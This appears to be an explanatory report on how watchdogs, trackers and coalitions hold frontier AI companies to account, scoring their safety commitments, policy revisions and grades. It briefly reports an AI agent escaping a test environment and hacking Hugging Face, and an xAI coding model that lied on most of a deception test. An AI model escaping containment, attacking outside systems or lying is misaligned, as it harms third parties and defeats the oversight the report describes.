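# How Civil Society Holds Frontier AI Companies to Account: Monitoring, Coalitions and Public Education

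## What civil society groups do to hold AI companies to account

Civil society means organisations outside government and business: charities, unions, campaign groups, foundations and academic projects. Some monitor the few companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The best known of these companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A watchdog is a group that monitors a company or industry and publishes what it finds. AI watchdogs compare a developer's conduct with its promises and the law, then try to get someone with power to act on the results.

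Most of this work is recent. The companies made their first broad set of safety promises in July 2023. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

### Why outsiders monitor the companies

Many of the rules for AI companies began as voluntary public commitments, and no official is responsible for noticing when a company breaks one. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, four large developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. The public learned from journalists that three of the four had still not given this access by late April 2024 (Politico, cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of how well different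 forms of AI governance hold up, describes another case, in which OpenAI dissolved the team it had set up to work on controlling far more capable future systems, and senior safety researchers left. Nothing in the companies' commitments obliged anybody to respond.

The companies also hold most of the evidence. They run the tests, write up the results and decide how much to publish. In June 2024 a group of current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies knew much about the risks of their systems that the public did not, had only weak duties to tell governments and had no duty to tell civil society (Computer Weekly, *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, 2024). The letter is now somewhat out of date because California and the EU have since added duties to publish, but companies still know more about the risks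 than the public does.

Regulators are few. The EU's AI Office, which supervises every provider of general-purpose models on the European market, had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found independent AI oversight bodies in 28 of the 135 countries it surveyed.

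Watchdogs fill some of the gap, but they cannot force companies to hand over documents or let them into their buildings. They depend on what companies publish, what insiders tell them and what they can test from outside.

### Accountability as a chain

Holding a company to account takes five steps. First, there must be a standard, meaning a promise or rule specific enough that a company can fall short of it. Second, someone must gather evidence of the company's conduct. Third, someone must judge whether that conduct meets the standard. Fourth, the verdict must reach people with power over the company, whether customers, staff, investors, voters, regulators or judges. Fifth, those people must impose a consequence, for example by cancelling a contract, resigning in large numbers, or issuing a fine or court order.

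In a hypothetical case, a company called Larkspur promises that outside biologists will test each new model before release for any help it could give someone making a weapon. Larkspur then releases a model with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, test results and safeguards. The card describes only tests by Larkspur's own staff. A watchdog compares the card with the promise, asks Larkspur to explain, gets no reply and publishes its finding that Larkspur broke its promise. A hospital chain that buys from Larkspur reads the finding and delays renewing its contract until outside biologists have tested the model.

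Each step mattered. If Larkspur had promised outside tests only "where appropriate", the watchdog would have had nothing to measure the company against. Without a system card, nobody outside the company could have told who ran the tests. Without the watchdog, the two documents might have been on the same website for a year before anyone compared them. If the finding had reached only people who already distrusted Larkspur, the hospitals would have renewed. And if every rival had also skipped the outside tests, the hospitals might have renewed despite the finding.

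Real cases are a little less strict than this chain, since a finding that nobody acts on this year can resurface in a hearing or lawsuit later. But the chain still explains how a group can do careful research and change nothing. Civil society is weakest at the consequence, because watchdogs can often produce the evidence and the verdict themselves but nearly always have to rely on others with the power to impose a consequence.

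### The standards, from promises to law

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. There were eight, and AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, has the list. The companies promised to:

- test their systems before release, partly through independent experts
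- share information on managing risks with each other, governments, civil society and academics
- protect unreleased model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model
- make it easy for outsiders to report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content
- report publicly what their systems can and cannot do
- give priority to research on risks to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

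Eight more companies joined that September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as a bridge to government action. Apple later became the sixteenth company to join. An Associated Press report, published by PBS as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), pointed out on the first day that some of the promises involved outside oversight, but nobody had settled who would audit the companies or hold them to account. Little lasting government action followed. Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress has passed no law to replace the commitments, which have no end date and no legal force.

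A more exacting set of commitments followed in May 2024, when sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them, before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and state in advance what they would do if a model came too close to one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, they promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

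Signatories to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which is about as close to a checkable standard as a voluntary text gets. But each company writes its own thresholds, and may withhold information if it judges that publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. The document records that more organisations had signed by February 2025, but the commitments remain voluntary.

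Part of their content has since become law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before deploying a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report on its capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results, which covers much the same ground as a system card. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York enacted its own law in December 2025, and Illinois did so in July 2026. Illinois went furthest by requiring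 large developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028, as National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) explains.

In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably partly because the law counts a developer's loss of control as a reportable incident when it results in death or injury, and a break-in at another firm does not obviously qualify. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still opened an investigation, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). Bonta said his team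 was also looking very closely at Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

State AI laws also face a federal threat, though SB 53 still stands. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. The only state law it singled out was a Colorado AI law, and in April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against that law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

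Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the duties it covers come from the AI Act and bind companies whether or not they sign. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, and one that doesn't must show this another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It soon used its power to investigate. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24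 August, and Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than thirty companies received them.

AI companies kept making new promises after the laws came in. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord. It provides for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called it morally binding. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) pointed out that the signatories agreed no penalties and left open who would choose the auditors or what standards the auditors would apply. The Associated Press had found nearly the same gap three years earlier.

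### The kinds of organisation

Some groups track companies' commitments and check them one by one. The simplest check, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes, is whether a company has published the documents it said it would. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), an academic study, is more thorough and scores all sixteen signatories on each of the eight promises. The Midas Project, an American nonprofit, has run a tracker for the Seoul commitments.

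Some groups rate companies against criteria they set themselves, so they can mark a company down for failing to do something it never promised to do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, gives developers letter grades in its AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how developers manage risk.

Whistleblower support groups help insiders disclose information that published documents leave out. The Signals Network, for example, helps them find lawyers and speak safely. The staff who signed the 2024 letter explained that AI workers need this help more than most because ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

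Some groups track political spending. OpenSecrets compiles US campaign and lobbying records, which readers can use to see whether a company that publicly calls for regulation is also paying to defeat it.

Some groups take their case to judges, who have the most direct power to compel companies to act. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund) sued five leading AI developers in San Francisco. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Associated Press, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Boston 25 News).

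Mass-membership campaigns bring large numbers of supporters, which matter most to politicians. PauseAI organises volunteers and street protests. On the American right, a coalition led by Humans First, including dozens of pastors and local activists, asked Trump to make safety testing compulsory before models are released, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Educators such as BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, work more slowly by giving people enough background to judge a company's claims for themselves.

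Few groups do only one kind of work, and nearly all of them depend on grants and donations. Public Citizen both lobbies and sues. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, and one of its staff, Jason Van Beek, signed the Humans First letter calling for their regulation. A company with a poor grade can easily reply that the institute isn't neutral, though there is nothing improper about doing both.

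### Present harms and catastrophic risks

These groups have disagreed about what to watch for. Some work on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance at work, and damage to children. Others worry mainly about catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, large cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape human control.

The split was plain at the 2023 UK summit on frontier risk. Twelve civil society organisations issued a joint statement there asking governments to prioritise well-established harms. The head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the twelve, said they feared the summit's narrow focus would distract from the ways AI already affected people's rights (CDT, 2023). The signatories also thought that laws, regulators and routes to compensation built for today's problems would lay the groundwork for dealing with later ones.

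Others reply that regulators will get no early practice with some dangers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that regulators should not ignore biological risks or loss of control merely because there had been no visible warning yet. She also wanted the AI Office to concentrate its small staff on the few providers with the most capable models. The disagreement matters in practice because the time officials spend on a frontier developer's biological tests is not available for other work.

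The two camps are closer on remedies than on priorities. This was already true in 2023, when the twelve organisations asked for independent testing and legal liability. In 2026 a coalition of more than 100 organisations, coordinated by the children's rights charity 5Rights, called on governments to require safety testing before deployment, according to Biometric Update's *Pressure grows for AI regulation focused on children’s safety*. Humans First also wants governments to require this testing, because it fears bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure.

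The Hugging Face hack probably narrowed the gap further, because it both harmed a company and was an example of the loss of control that people worried about catastrophe had warned of. The following month Public Citizen, a consumer group that had campaigned on ordinary products for decades, demanded binding rules on AI cyberattacks, as Common Dreams reported in *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. It took part in the November lawsuit alongside the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, and the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

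## Turning company promises into claims that can be checked

Many of the promises that civil society groups want to check are too vague to test as written. For example, the companies that signed the White House commitments promised to protect children, and almost any child-safety project could count as keeping that promise. Commitment trackers, who are mostly academics and small nonprofits, try to turn such promises into yes-or-no questions. Groups that follow corporate pledges on eggs and climate do much the same.

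### How tracking works

A tracker starts by collecting the exact text of the promises, including their scope, which can matter more than the promises themselves. In July 2023 the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company that never caught up with GPT-4 had promised very little. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani explains that when eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best one.

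The next job is to save every version of a policy, because companies rewrite their policies and take old pages down. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps such an archive. Its *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, starting in September 2023. Anthropic published four of them between February and May 2026. Someone who had saved only the latest version couldn't tell which commitments the company had dropped.

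The tracker then splits the text into parts small enough to judge and decides what evidence would count for each. For example, Salesforce had promised to pay outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems, and it cited its general reward scheme for software bugs as proof that it had kept this promise. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit because it hadn't specified that the scheme covered its AI systems. It is best to set rules about evidence before looking at any company, since otherwise a scorer can start accepting weak evidence from companies they like. In practice, though, people find the gaps in their rules by using them, and Wang and colleagues refined theirs as they went.

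The next steps are searching and scoring, preferably with two people who score separately and then compare results. The company should then get a chance to answer, partly out of fairness and partly because its answer can give the tracker something new to test. In February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its safety framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance, so the Midas Project asked where the evaluations for this update were. As Brittney Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further ones. A week afterwards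 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project took this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

Finally, the tracker has to do it all again, because a score describes a company on one date.

An early attempt had unusually good conditions because in October 2023 the UK government published 42 recommended safety practices, and six leading companies released their policies the same day at its request. For *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023), fifteen researchers gave each company 0, 1 or 2 points per practice, where 1 meant "maybe". Anthropic scored highest with 82% and Meta lowest with 48%. All six companies received a passing score for conducting research to advance AI safety, but the reviewers suspected that this practice was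 too vague for any company to fail.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues had a harder task, because only one of the eight White House commitments required companies to publish anything. They turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, keeping the original wording. An indicator is one narrow question on which a tracker scores a company. They gave each of 16 companies a 0 or 1 on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

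The researchers accepted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. This gave companies control over their scores, which the researchers thought fairer. They first read each company's main documents, such as model cards, technical reports and policies. Then they used a script to search Perplexity, an AI search engine, for what each company had done on each indicator, and checked the links it returned. Two of them scored all 480 pairs separately and agreed on 363, or about 76%. That rate is middling, since two people scoring by coin toss would agree half the time. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. All four settled the disputed scores together.

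The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The original seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments were already a better fit for the original signatories' business. Some of the gap may also reflect differences in paperwork, since the Forum publishes reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments.

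Some points were much easier to earn than others. Marking AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, largely because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks automatically. Four of Anthropic's 24 points came this way. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium. All 16 also reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. None got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on sharing safety information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

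### One commitment from text to score

The weakest results were on protecting model weights. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so protecting them is one of the more important promises. Wang and colleagues drew three indicators from this promise, and the table shows how three companies did on them.

| What companies promised | What counted as evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI | Nvidia |
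|---|---|---|---|---|
| To store and work with weights in a secure environment | Security controls specifically for weights; general cloud security didn't count | 1: described controls such as requiring two people to approve access | 1: described secure research environments | 0: sold such services to clients but didn't clearly say it used them itself |
| To run a programme for detecting insider threats | A programme covering the company's models or AI services | 1: its safety framework indicated that it had one | 0: nothing found | 0: same reason as above |
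| To limit access to staff who need it for their job | Limits on access to weights, not just to data or code | 0: described access controls, but not specifically for weights | 1: described a system that manages access to weights | 0: nothing found |

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore each scored 67%, and so did Microsoft.

The study's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, with eleven companies scoring zero, but its results section gives 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which received all three points by default because the researchers didn't think it developed frontier models. Counting Palantir as a zero gives 17%. The overall average is 53% either way, but the average for a single commitment can change considerably depending on how researchers score companies it doesn't really fit.

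A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence. It doesn't prove a breach, so it would be wrong to report that Apple broke 87% of its promises. Anthropic, for example, scored zero on the indicator for restricting access to its weights to staff who need it, because its documents didn't spell this out, but it would be very surprising if other staff had access. A company may also have good reason to keep quiet about its security, although at least one company met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

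A 1 means that a company published an account that met the criteria. Nobody outside the company checked whether the account was true, so it would also be wrong to report that OpenAI kept 83% of its promises. The researchers were also generous where the wording was vague. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

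These problems would shrink if companies had to explain how they were meeting each promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish this explanation within, for example, six months of signing. They thought other companies could easily copy Anthropic's web page, which already listed its commitments beside what it had done about them.

### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Seoul commitments were easier to check in one respect, because they set a deadline of 10 February 2025 for the safety frameworks. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) reported from its Seoul Commitment Tracker that ten of the sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed to publicly fulfil at least one component of the commitment. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

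The six companies that had fulfilled every component got no more than a B-, because the grades also reflected how good the policies were. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive behaviour by models.

Some of these results went out of date within months. xAI had met the deadline only with a draft made up largely of placeholders, and it published a fuller version in August 2025. By the end of that year twelve companies had frameworks, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed them against 65 criteria to determine what each company had committed to do. The Midas Project now also runs Watchtower, a dashboard that records changes to safety policies and apparent violations. This is probably more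 useful now than a report card tied to one deadline, since the main question is no longer whether most leading companies have a framework.

xAI's fuller framework contained an unusually precise promise. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI's defence was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. The number made the conflict easy to spot, but the two sides could still argue about which models it covered.

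### AI Lab Watch

A tracker that looks only for broken promises lets a company do well by promising nothing. AI Lab Watch avoided this problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran it alone, listed what he thought AI companies should do to prevent catastrophes, then scored seven companies on whether they did it. He weighted each item by its importance and by how much it revealed about a company.

His standards were far stricter. On protecting weights, he asked whether a company was preparing to stop the most capable state-level hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research, and no company scored above 5%. Wang and colleagues gave three companies 67% for the same promise, but he was judging whether the protection would be good enough. The best score for preparing for models that secretly work against their developers was 8%.

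Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't feel great about the numbers and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. He still thought the numbers were much better than nothing.

In September 2025 Stein-Perlman announced that he was no longer maintaining the site, though he might return or hand it to someone else. The loss was significant because tracking has to be repeated, and a site run by one person has nobody to continue it when that person stops. Its scores describe the companies as they were in 2025, so they miss the largest change yet to Anthropic's safety framework, made in February 2026. Stein-Perlman had also helped write the 2023 review of the UK's 42 practices, which suggests that few people do this work.

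A tracker is easier for others to continue if it publishes its methods and evidence. Wang and colleagues published the reason for every score along with their search scripts and sources, so a new team could rerun their study without starting from scratch, though it would still need funding.

### Promises that change

The steps so far work best when a promise stays the same, but companies can change their promises, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company used to describe the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell short, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that language.

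Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had in place but moved harder ones, such as security good enough to stop governments from stealing its model weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 2026). It also added two kinds of document. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it went ahead with them. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic (2026) says it will openly grade itself on, though it does not regard them as hard commitments. Trackers therefore have more evidence than before but fewer promises to compare it with.

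Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also found its own thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies gave unclear results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. According to the research organisation RAND, no company could currently reach the strictest security level Anthropic had in mind. The US government had also shown little interest in making everyone follow the same rules.

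Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, also justified the change by saying that the old policy had put Anthropic under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could have forced the company to slow down. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make a company's own test results less trustworthy, which is a problem for anyone trying to check them.

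Critics answer that this is why companies shouldn't write their own rules. Gallagher notes that two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. She thinks the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make commitments that Anthropic can't.

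Williams and Freund took a middle position. They pointed out that a pause would have been a costly and therefore believable warning, whereas a report that admits to unacceptable risk but defends the release anyway would attract much less attention. They also thought Anthropic should push harder for regulation if competition was really the problem. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they decided that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping one it wouldn't honour. That seems right for the future, but it doesn't excuse letting people rely on the promise for more than two years.

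Other companies have made similar changes. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Axios noted that the panel included several prominent researchers who were already very worried about advanced AI. Some of the promises had also been conditional. In February 2025, Google said in its framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions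 to avoid slowing development* (2026).

### When a revision is a breach

The answer depends first on what the company said about revising its promises. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to think the policy was more binding than that.

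The old versions support him only in part. In September 2023 the exception covered an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So the promise to pause had become much weaker sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it, as anyone who had saved both versions could have seen. The revision that dropped it probably did not breach the letter of the policy as it stood in early 2026.

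However, Anthropic had also promised at Seoul not to go ahead with a model whose risk it couldn't keep below the threshold, and it can't cancel that promise by editing its own policy. The Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, lets signatories change their approaches if they publish their reasons, as Anthropic did at length. But that clause is about how companies meet the commitments. If it also let them drop the central commitment, there would be almost no way to breach the agreement. The most sensible reading is that the promise still stands and that Anthropic would breach it by going ahead with such a model. Removing the pause language isn't itself a breach, but it makes one more likely.

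Whether revising a promise amounts to breaking it also depends on timing. Suppose Larkspur, the invented company from earlier, promises to stop work on any model that scores above 60 on a weapons test. Raising the limit to 80 while its best model scores 20 would weaken the promise. But if Larkspur raises the limit the week after a new model scores 65, it has avoided a duty to stop work that already applied, and most people would reasonably call that a breach, whatever the policy said about revisions.

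Anthropic says it made its changes before reaching the higher levels. The hardest part to judge is its threshold for AI that does AI research. Under the old policy, a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would have required the company to argue in detail that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new threshold is considerably higher, requiring a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Outsiders would need to know how close Anthropic's models were to the old threshold in February 2026 to tell whether this change was more like Larkspur's first revision or its second. Anthropic admits that it often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

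The revision probably has no direct consequences under SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. According to Gallagher, this leaves the detailed promises in a policy that isn't legally binding, while the binding document is vague.

Trackers can partly address this by scoring a company separately against its current policy and the strongest version it has published. They can also record when each promise changed, what reason the company gave and how close its models were to the limit at the time. Anthropic's entry would then show that it withdrew a promise to pause, even if it fully followed its new policy.

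## Grading and ranking the companies

Several groups try to measure how careful each AI company is overall by combining many kinds of evidence into a single grade. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers would find that comparison more useful than a tracker's record of whether a company kept a particular promise. The best known attempt is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published four times since November 2024. The latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies.

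### From evidence to a grade

The institute's staff start with 37 indicators, which they group into six domains. Some are narrow, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. Others are very broad, such as whether it has a credible strategy for avoiding catastrophe. Thirty-five come from the previous edition, and the two new ones cover serious safety incidents and military use.

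Staff pick the companies mainly by their models' rank on Arena, a public leaderboard, but they also want at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. This regional aim probably helped bring in Mistral, a French developer that had not appeared before.

They collected evidence until 3 June 2026, mostly from system cards, research papers, company policies, safety tests and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters that companies rarely publish, such as whether they have financial ties to their outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

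The evidence then goes to seven outside reviewers, of whom six are academics and one runs a campaign group. Each reviewer grades every company from A+ to F in the domains that match the reviewer's expertise. The institute averages these grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index grade whole domains, not single indicators, and each reviewer decides how much an indicator matters. In the study of the White House commitments, each indicator was worth one point, so anyone could see which facts had lost a company points. Anthropic's grade for current harms shows how much the index depends on reviewers' judgment. The company did well on standard safety tests, but the panel criticised its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians.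 The index has no formula for weighing the test results against that criticism. The reviewers' grades averaged B-, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how any reviewer reached theirs.

### The July 2026 results

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
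| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

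Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI received an F for current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

The companies' lowest grades are for existential safety. This domain covers a company's plan for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, its monitoring of models used inside the company, and the safety research it does or supports. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies, which did better than the others only because they had done more research and helped outside researchers. One reviewer doubted that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could serve as a company's main safety strategy, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

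The panel grades against absolute standards, so every company can fail at once. That seems right for a danger this serious, since being the best of a bad group wouldn't protect anyone. But when six of the nine companies get an F in a domain, readers learn almost nothing from the grades about how those six compare.

### Working through the arithmetic

The report counts an A as 4.0 points, a B as 3.0, a C as 2.0, a D as 1.0 and an F as 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus takes off 0.3. Anthropic's six letters, in the order of the table, therefore give:

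(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66, which is higher than the average of the letter grades because the institute averages the exact domain scores rather than the rounded letters. It also seems to round down. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but its overall grade is a C+, and xAI's 0.65 is just short of a D- (0.7) but counts as an F. If the institute rounds the domain scores the same way, each letter marks the bottom of a band, and Anthropic's exact domain scores are on average 0.11 higher than its letters suggest. The other eight companies fit this pattern, since their published scores are all higher than the averages of their letters. The gap is widest for Z.ai, whose letters average 0.57 against a published score of 0.88, because an F can mean anything from 0 to just under 0.7.

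The report gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its scorecard but as a C+ in its text. A C+ starts at 2.3, so the C is presumably correct. The discrepancy matters because OpenAI got a C+ in the previous edition, and the fall marked in the scorecard depends on 0.02 of a point.

### Changing the weights

Counting the six domains equally is also a choice. Information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four, so if reviewers weighted the indicators equally within each domain, an existential safety indicator would count two and a half times as much as an information sharing indicator.

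Someone who cares most about human extinction might want existential safety to count for half of the total. Based on the letter grades, that would give Anthropic 2.05, OpenAI 1.78, Google DeepMind 1.57 and Meta 0.63. The scores drop but the order stays the same. No set of weights can reorder the top three on their letter grades, because Anthropic matches or beats OpenAI in every domain, and OpenAI matches or beats Google DeepMind. The only sign of a different order is in risk assessment, where Anthropic and OpenAI both round to a C+ but the institute says OpenAI leads. A reader who cared about almost nothing else would put OpenAI first.

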